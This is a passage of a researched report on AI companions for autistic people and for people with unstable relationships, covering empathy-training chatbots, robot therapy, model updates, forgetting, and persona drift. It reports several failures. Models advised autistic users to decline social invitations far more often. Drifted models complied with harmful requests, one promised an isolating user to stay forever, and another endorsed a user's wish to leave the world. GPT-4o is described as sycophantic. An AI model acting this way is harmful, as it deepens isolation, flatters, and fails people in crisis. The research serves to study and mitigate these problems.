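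None of the trials or surveys selected people for having unstable relationships, and those people may have a different fear. Daniel is afraid that new people will dislike him, while Mara is afraid that people who already love her will leave. Talking to an AI that can't leave does little to disprove her fear. She would learn more if she told her partner she had been unfair to him, didn't ask three times whether he forgave her, and found that he still came home the next day.

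This works only if her prediction is wrong. If he really does threaten to leave whenever she admits a mistake, repeating the experiment will only teach her to expect it, and an AI that keeps encouraging her to try again would be giving her bad advice.

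## Predictable practice and its transfer to people in autism

Many autistic people find others hard to predict, so an AI that always responds by the same rule could be a good partner for practicing conversation. But this practice could also prepare them poorly, because the people they want to talk to will be less predictable.

None of the studies of autistic people described here selected participants whose relationships kept breaking down. They are still useful because a few tested whether practice with a machine changes how someone talks to a person, which studies of companion apps almost never test.

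### Why predictability might matter

Suppose Owen, who is autistic, works in a library. A colleague answers his "good morning" cheerfully on Monday and grunts at him on Tuesday. Owen can't tell whether she slept badly or he has offended her, and he spends the morning going over what he said to her the day before.

Research cited in *Pivotal Response Treatment with and without robot-assistance for children with autism* (van den Berk-Smeekens, de Korte and colleagues, 2021) suggests that autistic children find uncertainty harder to tolerate than other children do. Robots may suit them because a robot can repeat itself and give simpler social signals. *Social Humanoid Robots for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders* (Puglisi, Caprì and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot called KASPAR as more predictable and less ambiguous than a person. KASPAR can smile, frown and move its eyes but has few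 other expressions.

Some theories go further and treat autism itself as a difference in how the brain makes predictions. They start from the idea that people perceive a mixture of what they expect and what their senses deliver. In the simplest version,

perceived warmth = *w* × expected warmth + (1 − *w*) × actual warmth,

where *w* is the weight on the expectation. Say Owen expects a greeting that rates 8 out of 10 for warmth and gets a 4. If his *w* is 0.7, he perceives a 6.8 and the greeting seems more or less normal. If it is 0.3, he perceives a 5.2 and something seems wrong. The psychologists Elizabeth Pellicano and David Burr proposed in 2012 that autistic people give less weight to expectations, which would fill an ordinary day with small surprises that other people smooth over.

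Another theory attributes the difference to learning. In a laboratory task, Rebecca Lawson and colleagues found signs that autistic adults overestimate how changeable their surroundings are. Someone who does this would take a single grunt from a colleague as a sign that the colleague's opinion of him had changed, while someone else would assume the colleague was having a bad morning.

The evidence for these theories is suggestive but scattered. Researchers have found differences between autistic and non-autistic people on many tests of prediction, but the tests range from anticipating a sound to guessing what a person will do next. Few studies give several of these tests to the same people, so it is unclear whether autistic people share one general difference in prediction or have different ones. Even if one of these theories is right, it better explains why Owen might like a predictable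 partner than how he would learn from one, since he already copes with the predictable greetings.

### What counts as transfer

Skills practiced with an AI can transfer to other people to different degrees. Suppose Owen practices sympathetic replies in an app. He might then be able to reply sympathetically to a new prompt in the same app, to a stranger on a video call, to a colleague who mentions a bad day while he is shelving books, or, a year after he last opened the app, to a friend whose father has died. He wanted to be able to do the last of these, which least resembles what he practiced.

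Users can score higher in an app simply because they have learned what it rewards. In *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (Stanford HAI, 2025), Lynn Koegel, an autism specialist at Stanford, says that a lot of AI research shows autistic people improving at a program but doesn't show that they improve in real life. She made real-life improvement the main goal of her own trial.

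### Four weeks with Noora

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*, Koegel, Ponder and colleagues describe Noora, a chatbot they built to teach what they call verbal empathy, meaning a relevant, supportive reply when someone shares good or bad news.

The software starts each exercise by reading a remark aloud, such as a complaint about a stressful job. The user marks the remark as positive, neutral or negative, finds out whether that was right, and then types or speaks a reply. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, grades the reply. If the reply shows empathy, the user sees confetti and a comment on what worked. If the user answers "Well mine isn't," the feedback explains that this could sound uncaring and offers a better reply.

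Most of this is scripted. The researchers wrote or checked about 330 opening remarks in advance and wrote the model answers, so GPT-4 generated only the grades and comments. Users can't change the subject or chat. Koegel and colleagues designed it that way partly because autistic adults may trust chatbots too readily and become more isolated. Noora is therefore steady, in that it is always available and patient and applies the same test to every reply. It doesn't always approve, though, because many replies fail. Of the four AIs that Mara wrote to, Noora is most like the one with the steady rule, though it can do far less.

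The trial included 30 autistic people aged 11 to 35 who could hold a conversation but seldom responded with empathy. Half used Noora and half joined a waitlist. The researchers asked the Noora group to do ten exercises a day, five days a week, for four weeks.

To measure transfer, a specialist talked to each participant by video for about 20 minutes before and after the four weeks. In each call she mentioned at least three pieces of bad news and two of good news, such as waking up with a headache or having a great weekend at the beach. In all but two of the later calls, she didn't know which group the participant was in. The share of empathetic replies rose from 17% to 51% in the Noora group and from 29% to 31% in the waitlist group. The test statistic implies that if you picked one person at random from each group, the Noora user would have improved more about 84% of the time.

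This is the most direct evidence so far that practice with a chatbot can change how autistic people talk to other people, but the trial has several weaknesses. Because of a software fault, the researchers replaced the first ten people assigned to Noora with ten others matched to people in the waitlist group, so ten of the 15 Noora users were apparently not randomly assigned. The Noora group also started with lower scores, which left more room to improve. A call could include as few as five remarks, so a single reply could change someone's score by 20 percentage points. About a third of the Noora users improved only slightly.

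The test was also fairly close to the practice, since the person on the call was an expert on autism who made remarks much like Noora's. Nobody checked whether participants made friends, kept jobs or still replied with empathy a few months later.

Dolan (2026), in *Stanford scientists' AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show*, describes a follow-up study in a more everyday setting. Three autistic interns at a hospital, aged 19 to 22, used Noora before or after their shifts three days a week. Job coaches chatted with them without warning during the working day, mentioning a mistake at work or feeling overwhelmed, and recorded how they replied. The interns started using Noora at different times, so if each improved only after starting, a change at the hospital would be unlikely to explain the improvement.

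All three interns improved. The first went from giving empathetic replies about half the time to between 75% and 100% of the time. The second rose from an average of 29% to steady, high scores. The third gave mostly brief, literal replies until the researchers let him dictate his answers to Noora instead of typing them, and he eventually reached 90%. The remarks came from a job coach rather than a coworker who was really upset, and three people are too few to tell how often this would work. But the coach made them unannounced and in the middle of a job, which makes them harder to respond to than remarks in a scheduled call.

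Noora's users may have found it easier than Mara would to carry their practice over to people. They correctly marked the remarks as positive, neutral or negative 93% of the time, so most of them could already tell that a twisted ankle was bad news, but they didn't know how to reply. Before the training, one participant answered that remark with "I don't know what to say". Four weeks later, the same participant asked whether a friend with a broken shoulder needed surgery. Mara probably knows how to complain without accusing anyone, but she loses that ability when she is frightened at ten at night, and ten calm exercises a day might not bring it back.

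### Robots as practice partners

Researchers have run more trials with robots than with chatbots, nearly all in children. In a Dutch trial by van den Berk-Smeekens and colleagues, 73 autistic children aged 3 to 8 received usual care, a behavioral therapy called pivotal response treatment, or the same therapy with a small humanoid robot. The therapist used the robot to prompt the child to ask for things or make comments, and to reward attempts. The robot took part for the first 15 minutes of 14 sessions, or three and a half hours in all.

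Three months after treatment ended, parents reported a clear improvement in social skills for 50% of the children in the robot group, compared with 12% of those who had the therapy without a robot and 20% of those in usual care. Teachers saw no difference between the groups. Parents knew whether their child had worked with a robot, which could have influenced their ratings, though some teachers may have known too. Teachers also saw the children in a setting where the robot had not been used.

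A standard autism assessment, in which a clinician plays and talks with the child, provides better evidence. The clinicians didn't know which treatment a child had received. By the end of treatment, 64% of the robot group had moved to a milder category, compared with 14% and 22% in the other groups. This looks like transfer to a human partner, but van den Berk-Smeekens and colleagues found that children who had worked with the robot spontaneously started exchanges with a therapist no more often than those who had the therapy alone. Only one therapist had learned to operate the robot, so some of its apparent benefit may have come from her.

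Other trials have had mixed results. HealthDay's *Robot assisted therapy beneficial for children with autism* (2026) describes two trials by Daniel David and colleagues, with 69 and 63 young children, in which robot-assisted therapy worked about as well as conventional therapy. According to Scimex's *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism*, the children were less likely to lose interest when the robot was there. If predictability made social skills much easier to learn, the robot groups should also have learned more.

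*Application of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Social and Psychological Enhancement of Students* (Tsapanou, Bouka and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a Hong Kong trial of 60 children, social communication improved most in the group taught by a robot. According to PsyPost, a therapist taught a second group the same material, also over 12 weekly sessions, and a third group had no lessons.

These trials can't show that predictability was responsible, because a robot differs from a therapist in many other ways, including being a toy. Bob Schadenberg and colleagues tested predictability more directly by having 24 autistic children do activities with a robot whose behavior varied either a little or a lot. The children kept taking part in both cases, but with the less predictable robot they gradually looked away from the activity more. That is a reason to start with a predictable partner, though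 the experiment didn't measure what the children could later do with people.

Two studies in the review by Tsapanou and colleagues suggest that predictability alone isn't enough. In one, 45 children practiced with either a humanoid robot or a small toy robot. Both robots were presumably predictable, but only the humanoid one improved the children's understanding of what other people think, perhaps because it was more like a person. In the other, 65 children with autism or Down syndrome had therapy with either a live dog or a robotic one. The live dog, surely the less predictable, did more to help them tune in to others' emotions.

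This research includes almost no adults. *Artificial intelligence-supported therapeutic interventions for autism spectrum disorder* (Kuca, Stencel and colleagues, 2026) covers the 14 studies that met its criteria, none of which included adults. A four-year-old learning to take turns with a robot is in a very different situation from Owen with his colleague.

### Training ground and refuge

Autistic adults have described using companion apps for both practice and escape. Elías López, a 34-year-old data analyst, told Scientific American that the companion app Paradot is "like a training ground where I can feel safe" (*For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks*). He used it to work out how to tell people that he is autistic. When he told some people, they reacted quite differently from how he had feared.

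By López's own account, that is transfer, and it involved the risk that practice with a kind AI usually leaves out. Predictability also helps him when he starts to feel attracted to one of the app's characters, because its predictable replies end the attraction. A less predictable app might have been harder to leave. But he thinks the characters agree too much, and says they "say 'yes' to everything."

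Others seem to use companions more as a refuge. The same article mentions many autistic and otherwise neurodivergent people on Reddit who describe falling in love with theirs, some happily and some not. Catherine Lord, a psychologist who specializes in autism, worries that such apps could deepen isolation when people use them without a therapist's guidance. She may be right, but a refuge isn't necessarily a problem. If Owen has spent eight hours working out what his colleagues mean, an hour with a companion he doesn't have to interpret could leave him with more energy to see a friend on Saturday, or it could replace seeing the friend.

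Access to a chatbot doesn't always lead autistic people to bond with it. In *Can I be More Social with a Chatbot?* (2024), six autistic and six non-autistic adults chatted with a scripted chatbot called Kuki for one to four weeks, about 13 minutes a day. The researchers saw no sign of a relationship forming. But the autistic participants trusted Kuki more than the non-autistic participants did and wanted deeper conversations and more empathy from it, while the others mostly tested what it could do. Kuki was much cruder than current companion chatbots, and people who trust a chatbot that much might be more affected by one that could meet their expectations.

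### Who should adapt to whom

Some autistic people object to training like Noora's. When a conversation between Owen and his colleague goes wrong, each has misread the other, but only Owen is given training. In 2012, the autistic sociologist Damian Milton called this mutual misunderstanding the double empathy problem. He argued that autistic and non-autistic people struggle to understand each other because their experiences and ways of communicating differ, and that it is a mistake to treat the failure as the autistic person's alone.

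Experiments give this idea some support. Catherine Crompton and colleagues had people pass a story down a line, as in the game of telephone. Lines of autistic people preserved it about as well as lines of non-autistic people, and mixed lines did worse. A larger study by the same group later found no disadvantage for mixed lines, so the mismatch may matter more in some situations than others. These studies also measured how well people pass on a story, which is easier to score than how well they comfort someone.

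The blog Autism Answers Back applies the objection to Noora, calling it a "one-way adaptation program graded by neurotypical comfort." The writer would prefer a version that trains both sides of the conversation. The writer also objects to publicizing the work as autistic people learning empathy, saying it reinforces a stereotype that something is wrong with how they communicate.

One of Noora's mistakes shows what the writer means. When the chatbot mentioned feeling stressed, a participant replied, "Sorry to hear that. Me too." Noora marked this wrong because it turned the focus to the participant, but the human raters thought it was fine. People often show sympathy by mentioning a similar experience of their own, and some autistic people say this is how they usually do it. The raters agreed with Noora's grades 85% of the time, so a user doing ten exercises a day would get one or two questionable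 grades, and could learn to avoid replies a friend would have liked.

Koegel and colleagues reply that they support acceptance, but many autistic people want help with conversation. Of the 53 people they asked, 51 said they wanted to socialize better. Twenty autistic people tried Noora before the trial and suggested changes. The program accepts many different replies as correct.

This answers the charge that the researchers imposed the training on people. It doesn't quite settle who should adapt, since people may want to change mainly because others treat them badly as they are. Fitting in can also involve masking, the effort to hide autistic traits, which research cited in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) links to serious harm to mental health. Learning to ask about a friend's broken shoulder probably isn't masking if Owen cares about the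 shoulder and never knew how to show it, but learning never to say "me too" might be.

Non-autistic people can be trained too. In one prototype, they talk to a simulated autistic character and get feedback on their misunderstandings. So far, 12 people have tried it in a laboratory. Owen's colleague could do a lot without any software by telling him on Tuesday that she had slept badly.

### Advice to stay home

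Owen can practice conversation only by having conversations, and a general-purpose chatbot may advise him to avoid them. Autistic people often ask AI for social advice, partly because asking other people is risky. Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024) point out in *It's the only thing I can trust* that autistic workers who face stigma turn to coworkers, friends and family for such help despite the emotional risks. Some users tell the AI that they are autistic, hoping for advice that fits them.

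Wohn's team tested how this affects the advice. They wrote a dilemma for each of 12 common stereotypes about autistic people, such as being introverted or uninterested in romance. In the introversion dilemma, coworkers invite the user for drinks after a long day, and the tired user asks whether to go or politely decline. Six AI models then wrote variations, which gave 120 versions of each dilemma.

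The researchers first checked that the dilemmas measured what they were supposed to by having the user claim either the stereotypical trait or its opposite, such as being introverted or extroverted. The advice changed significantly in 64 of 72 combinations of model and stereotype. They then compared prompts in which the user disclosed autism with identical prompts that didn't mention it. In total, they collected about 345,000 responses.

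Disclosing autism significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations. The largest changes were in advice about invitations. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining 15.5% of the time when the user didn't mention autism and 74.4% when the user did. The other models' advice changed less, but in the same direction. The table gives approximate ratios, calculated from the gaps Wohn and colleagues report.

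| Model | Times as likely to advise declining after disclosure |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.7 |

If Owen asked Claude 3.5 Haiku every week for 50 weeks whether to go out for drinks, and always followed its advice, he would stay home about 8 times if he hadn't mentioned his autism and about 37 times if he had. Most of the models were also more likely to advise users who mentioned their autism to skip a date, avoid a confrontation and choose something familiar over something new.

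Stereotypes explain only part of this. If the advice changed only because of a stereotype that autistic people are introverted, autism should have changed it most in the same dilemmas as introversion did. That was roughly true of invitations for some models, but the correlations averaged over all the stereotypes were low, from 0.01 to 0.33 depending on the model. Some of the shift may come from a general tendency to give more cautious advice to anyone who discloses a diagnosis.

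The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves, with the models' help, and made the models choose between two options. In a real conversation, a chatbot could suggest a compromise, such as going for one drink and leaving at seven.

The cautious advice wasn't obviously wrong, either. The user in the dilemma about drinks is already exhausted, and a noisy bar may be harder for an autistic person than for their coworkers. The researchers showed some of the results to 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about them. One appreciated the caution and didn't want an AI to push them into burnout. Another was furious that a model had discouraged someone from asking a person out. A third said of such advice, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you."

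Several participants had assumed that the models' reasons were condescending, but softened when they read explanations that mentioned the user's comfort. This is slightly worrying, because a single answer with a kind explanation would look reasonable to Owen, and he couldn't know that leaving out one sentence would have got him the opposite answer.

Most participants would still tell an AI that they were autistic. One suggested asking the same question with and without the disclosure and comparing the answers. Another suggested describing the relevant traits instead of naming the diagnosis. Owen could write that loud rooms tire him after an hour and that he would like to know his colleagues better. That would give the AI reason both to help him go and to let him leave early.

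## Changes in an AI's character, by update or by drift

An AI's character often changes, although people who hope that a steady AI will make users more secure and people who fear that it will make them dependent both assume that it stays the same. Suppose Mara has confided in the same AI for a year. The company could replace the model overnight, and the AI that used to be warm could become brisk. The AI could also begin a conversation having forgotten who her partner is, or change character partway through one. Only the first of these changes is one that somebody decides to make.

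### Replika's update in 2023

Replika used to let paying subscribers flirt and role-play sex with their companions. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on the app. Replika tightened its age checks. It also removed erotic role-play in every country without warning users, and companions that used to flirt back began replying "let's change the subject."

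Some users wrote about heartbreak and sexual rejection, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On March 24, the company let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and positive posts from 24 to 60. Many of the posts that seemed joyful were jokes, nostalgia or tips for getting around the new filter. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. It fell slightly around the same date in 2022 and around another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the time of year nor updates in general explain the rise.

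Posts with phrases that suggest mental health problems, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. In a manual reading of 100 posts that software had classified as sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to the complete loss of the companion. Some users reacted as though someone had died or left them. The posts don't show how common this was, because users who deleted the app without much distress had little reason to write about it.

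### Mourning for a companion

De Freitas and his team then tested whether users would mourn a companion or only be annoyed at losing a product they liked. They asked 120 Replika users to imagine that each of these had ceased to exist: their Replika, a pet, and their favorite app, brand, car, voice assistant and video game character. For each, users rated from 0 to 100 how disappointed they would be and how much they would mourn. The mourning score included a question about whether life would have less meaning.

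People expected to mourn their Replika (64) more than any of the other technologies or the brand (47), and they expected to mourn only the pet more (75). They expected losing a favorite app to disappoint them about as much as losing their Replika (both 75). This contrast is good evidence that the mourning score measured something other than ordinary frustration with a company.

The survey measured what people expected to feel, and people often overestimate how much a loss will upset them. The researchers also recruited through Replika's official forums, where the most devoted users are likely to be, and about half of the participants saw their Replika as a partner. The list didn't include people, so the result doesn't show how losing an AI companion compares with losing a friend.

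In an experiment, 320 users of various companion apps imagined that the company had updated their companion that day. Some imagined that the companion stayed the same, and others that it turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that they could restore the old version. The table shows how much they expected to mourn.

| Imagined update | Old version gone | Old version available |
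|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to go back to the earlier version reduced mourning for a companion that had turned cold, but people still mourned much more than if it had never changed. When the companion hadn't changed, the same option made people mourn slightly more. De Freitas and colleagues suspect that the option made people wonder whether the update had changed something they hadn't noticed. Someone who watches closely for signs of rejection might be especially prone to this suspicion, but the researchers didn't test that.

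Even changes that an engineer could reasonably call upgrades can feel like a loss to users. In another experiment, 302 users imagined one of three scenarios. Mourning scores were 14 for no change, 21 for a companion that understood their emotions better and stayed on topic, and 40 for a more capable companion that talked to over 8,000 other people and was in love with over 600 of them.

### The replacement and retirement of GPT-4o

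OpenAI built GPT-4o as a general assistant, but some users became attached to it. In August 2025, the company made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, after many requests from paying customers. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had brought GPT-4o back partly because some subscribers needed more time to adapt.

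This time, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure makes the group sound smaller than it was. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people. Most users also couldn't have chosen GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers.

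Users who moved from GPT-4o to a newer model soon faced another change. OpenAI had argued that improvements in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made the switch workable. It then retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, less than a month after GPT-4o, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines the #Keep4o protest, which began in August 2025. According to The Decoder's summary, *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*, about 27% of 1,482 posts showed emotional attachment, for example by giving the model a name or calling it a friend. Posts that described the change of model as forced were more likely to demand rights and fair treatment, but no more likely to express grief. Losing the choice seems to have made people angrier but not more bereaved. The study describes some of these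 patterns as suggestive because the sample was small.

Some users tried to move their companion to the new model but found that a name and a saved description were not enough to preserve its character. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, quotes one user who was grieving because the companions were "nothing like themselves on GPT-5", though the user knew that other people had managed the transfer. Another user, in the #Keep4o posts, had named a companion Rui and felt he was no longer Rui without GPT-4o.

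The published version of the Replika research, *Mourning the loss of AI companions* (2026), compares the two events. De Freitas reports that both updates caused a backlash, but that Replika users expressed more sadness, used more language that suggested poor mental health, and more often described the companion's personality as completely gone. With both products, signs of poor mental health and pleas for the old version were more common among users who wrote about the chatbot as an attachment figure. The two companies changed different things, so we can't tell whether Replika users reacted more strongly because they were more attached or because sexual rejection hurts more than a change of tone.

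An update can also improve an AI's standards while making its character less stable. The Decoder describes GPT-4o as people-pleasing. If its replacement told Mara that she had been unfair to her partner, she might feel that she had lost a friend. Her distress would be real, but it wouldn't show that the old model had been better for her. Replika also had a good reason to keep sexual content away from minors, but that didn't require its companions to reject every adult user without warning.

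In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) expect such endings to become more frequent as regulators require protections for vulnerable users. They report that no platform had designed a way for these relationships to end.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A companion can also disappear because the company behind it runs out of money. Vulnerability to a product's closure is one of four traits that *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) analyzes in detail, although the paper offers hypotheses and does not test them. Character.AI became a real example a year later.

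Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 and put itself up for sale. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but a judge made the company name it, a New York investment firm. On December 2, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named the same bidder as the winner, with a bid of over $32 million for the consumer platform, including its brand, apps and AI models. The company says the platform will keep running under its new owner.

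The sale is better for users than a shutdown, but their companions' characters now depend on a buyer they didn't choose. The new owner could keep the models as they are, replace them with cheaper ones or make the characters pushier about subscriptions.

The sale also shows that continuity conflicts with privacy. Forty-two state attorneys general tried to block it. According to them, the company's data includes intimate chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. A companion needs a record of past conversations to refer to them later. Deleting the records erases its history with the user, but keeping them means they can be sold to a stranger.

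### Forgetting between conversations

Unlike a person, a language model retains nothing from one reply to the next, as Natangelo (2025) explains in *The Narrative Continuity Test*. Each time Mara sends a message, the software gives the model the whole conversation again, up to a maximum length called the context window. When the conversation exceeds that length, the software drops the oldest parts, however important they are. To carry information into a later conversation, the software has to save notes and insert them there. In Natangelo's example, a user mentions a food allergy in the first conversation and gets meal suggestions in the fifth that ignore it. The note may still exist, but the software didn't retrieve it.

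Some omissions from an AI's record of past conversations could matter a lot to someone with unstable relationships. Suppose Mara told the AI in March that her partner sometimes blocks the door when they argue. If the AI has no record of this in June, it might apply the same standards to incomplete facts and help her draft an apology that it would have advised against in March.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi) shows how users cope when AI companions forget. It analyzes 3,930 Reddit posts that software classified as probably written by teenagers. One user kept reminding a character of their shared history, but it kept forgetting. Others wrote biographies for their companions, saved prompts or copied old conversations into new accounts. One expected that a copy of the character on another service wouldn't feel like the same companion.

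The companion is supposed to be dependable, but these users work to keep it that way. A companion that demands reassurance also reverses the usual roles, but here the relationship continues only if the user maintains it, even though the AI doesn't ask for care.

Small details can matter too. One user wanted a character's familiar wording, emojis and excited punctuation back after an update, and another described a changed character as dead. Outages can also cause distress. One user reported having a panic attack after waking to find the site down, and another built a replacement platform with an AI coding tool because they found waiting intolerable. The researchers searched for posts about dependence and distress, so these accounts show that such reactions can happen but not how common they are. The researchers also couldn't verify anyone's age.

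In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory of earlier conversations made no difference to people's emotional or social health. But the AIs without memory lacked it from the start, so the trial didn't test the effect of losing it. Being forgotten by a companion that used to remember is probably harder to accept than starting afresh each day.

### Drift within a conversation

An AI's character can change during an evening even if its model stays the same and its memory is perfect. Language models can write as a pirate, a poet or a lawyer. Developers train them to write mainly as one character, a helpful assistant, but don't remove the others. In persona drift, a model gradually moves away from its trained character during a conversation.

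*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure this drift in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three open-weight models that anyone can download and inspect internally.

The researchers instructed each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked it the same 240 questions in each role. As it answered, they recorded its activations, the internal numbers that Kirk and colleagues adjusted to control an AI's warmth, and averaged them for each role. They also asked the questions without assigning a role, to get an average for the default assistant. Subtracting the average of all the roles from the assistant's average gave them a direction in the space of possible activations, which they call the Assistant Axis. The further a reply's activations lie in this direction, the more the model is behaving like its default assistant.

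As a check, the researchers used a standard statistical method to find the main way the roles differed. They found a similar direction in all three models, with characters such as evaluators and consultants towards the assistant's end and ghosts and bards towards the other. This direction therefore seems to be a major feature of how these models represent characters.

Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models being tested stayed close to the assistant character when they helped with coding or writing, but moved much further from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened whichever AI played the user.

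The researchers also looked at which messages came just before the replies furthest from the assistant. Some pressed the model to reflect on its own nature or describe its experiences, some asked it to write in a particular voice, and others were emotional disclosures. In one, a user described a pottery class where their hands had shaken badly. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and practical advice kept the model close to the assistant.

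The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. "Drift" is therefore a slightly misleading word. The model doesn't simply move further away the longer it talks, and a practical question can bring it back. Mara will probably get the usual assistant if she asks how to reheat the dinner, but she is more likely to get a different character if she writes that she can't bear to be left again. The models resemble the AI that mirrored her mood in that her latest message strongly influences which character seems to be answering.

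Moving away from the assistant persona isn't always harmful, since a model playing a poet, for example, may be harmless. To test whether it increases the risk of harm, the researchers gave Qwen a role in one message and a harmful request in the next. The further Qwen had moved from the assistant persona, the more often it complied (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). The role also mattered, as Qwen complied more often when playing demons than angels, although both were about equally far from the assistant persona.

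Two of the case studies come close to Mara's situation. In one, a simulated user confided a traumatic experience to Qwen and became more and more withdrawn. When the user vowed never to talk to anyone else again, Qwen promised to stay forever and never ask them to change that. In the other, Llama was cautious at first, but later told an increasingly attached user that it had never interacted with anyone like them. It eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind and missed that this was an emergency. Both models began to behave like the most possessive companion apps, though no one had designed them to. The researchers chose these conversations to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how often it occurs.

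### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also tested a way to keep a model from moving too far from the assistant. Activation capping sets a minimum position on the Assistant Axis. If the activations fall below the minimum, the software moves them back up to it, and otherwise leaves them alone. In symbols:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

Here, *h* is the list of activations at one layer of the model, and *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to a length of 1. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results gives *h*·*v*, the position on the axis. The minimum for this position is *τ*.

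Suppose a layer had only two activations, with *h* = (1, 2), *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *τ* = 3.2. The position is 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2, which is 1 below the minimum, so the formula adds 1 × *v* and changes *h* to (1.6, 2.8), whose position is 3.2. If the position had been 4, it would have been 0.8 above the minimum. The smaller of 0.8 and 0 is 0, so *h* would not have changed.

Real layers have thousands of activations, and the researchers had to cap several layers at once (8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80). They set the minimum at roughly the default assistant's average position.

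Lu and colleagues tested capping with 1,100 adversarial prompts, which try to get a model to adopt a harmful character. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. That figure doesn't necessarily apply to people in distress, because the researchers tested those conversations only by replaying the case studies. In the replays, the capped models remained supportive but suggested talking to other people, and Llama recognized the user's emotional distress. Lu and colleagues don't claim that these replies were the best possible.

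Capping also preserves whatever character the developer has trained. If the default assistant tells both Mara and her partner that they were right, capping will make it more reliably sycophantic. Capped models might also seem colder to people who are upset, which is worth checking. Their scores on the emotional intelligence test didn't fall, but answering its 171 problems is different from talking for an evening with someone who is afraid of being left.

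### Drift in newer models

The three models in the Assistant Axis research were much weaker than the best commercial systems, and none used the step-by-step reasoning that is now common. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models from ten organizations for drift. They paused a real programming session with 1,242 user messages at different points and asked unrelated personal questions, such as what the model's favorite programming language was. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless text of the same length.

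After the real session, 17 of the 23 models sounded less like their usual assistant persona, by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. A model that normally said it had no preferences might now say it loved Python. The change often appeared by the researchers' first check and didn't steadily increase after that, so drift doesn't require an unusually long conversation.

This result may not contradict the finding that coding keeps models close to the assistant persona, because Lu and colleagues measured activations during short chats, while Ding's team interrupted a very long session and scored the wording of the answers. Drifting into a favorite programming language is also harmless. Ding's study shows that newer models can still drift, but not how they behave with someone in distress.

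Ding and colleagues found that a brief reminder of how the assistant should behave, together with an example, restored its usual manner in nearly all the models they tested. Their control tests suggest that almost any short interruption might have worked. If this also holds for emotional conversations, a developer could steady an AI's behavior without access to its activations, but nobody seems to have tested it in such conversations.

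### Who loses the steadiness

An AI's character may be least consistent with the people who rely most on its consistency. People who confide in a chatbot send the kind of messages that moved the three open-weight models away from their assistant persona. They also have a longer shared history that the chatbot could forget and, judging by the Reddit posts about Replika and GPT-5, are likely to find an update more distressing if they see the chatbot as an attachment partner. People who use it for recipes and spreadsheets send the kind of messages that keep it in character, and they probably won't notice a new model's tone.

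The part of this argument about drift is an extrapolation. Simulated users may disclose their feelings more neatly than real people do, and commercial developers may already train their models to stay steady in such conversations. The research on newer models used programming sessions, so it can't show whether those models drift when users disclose their feelings.

No one has tested the further claim that these breaks do more harm to people with unstable relationships. De Freitas suggests that updates could make an AI's support seem unreliable and so cause anxious attachment, as unreliable care may in children. Mara, for example, might read a brisker tone as proof that even the AI has had enough of her. But people who have been through many ruptures might recover from this one faster, or decide that the AI was never any good and stop using it. Some might even benefit. The volunteers who gave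 up AI assistants for two weeks saw slightly more of other people, although they had agreed to stop and knew when they would get the assistants back.

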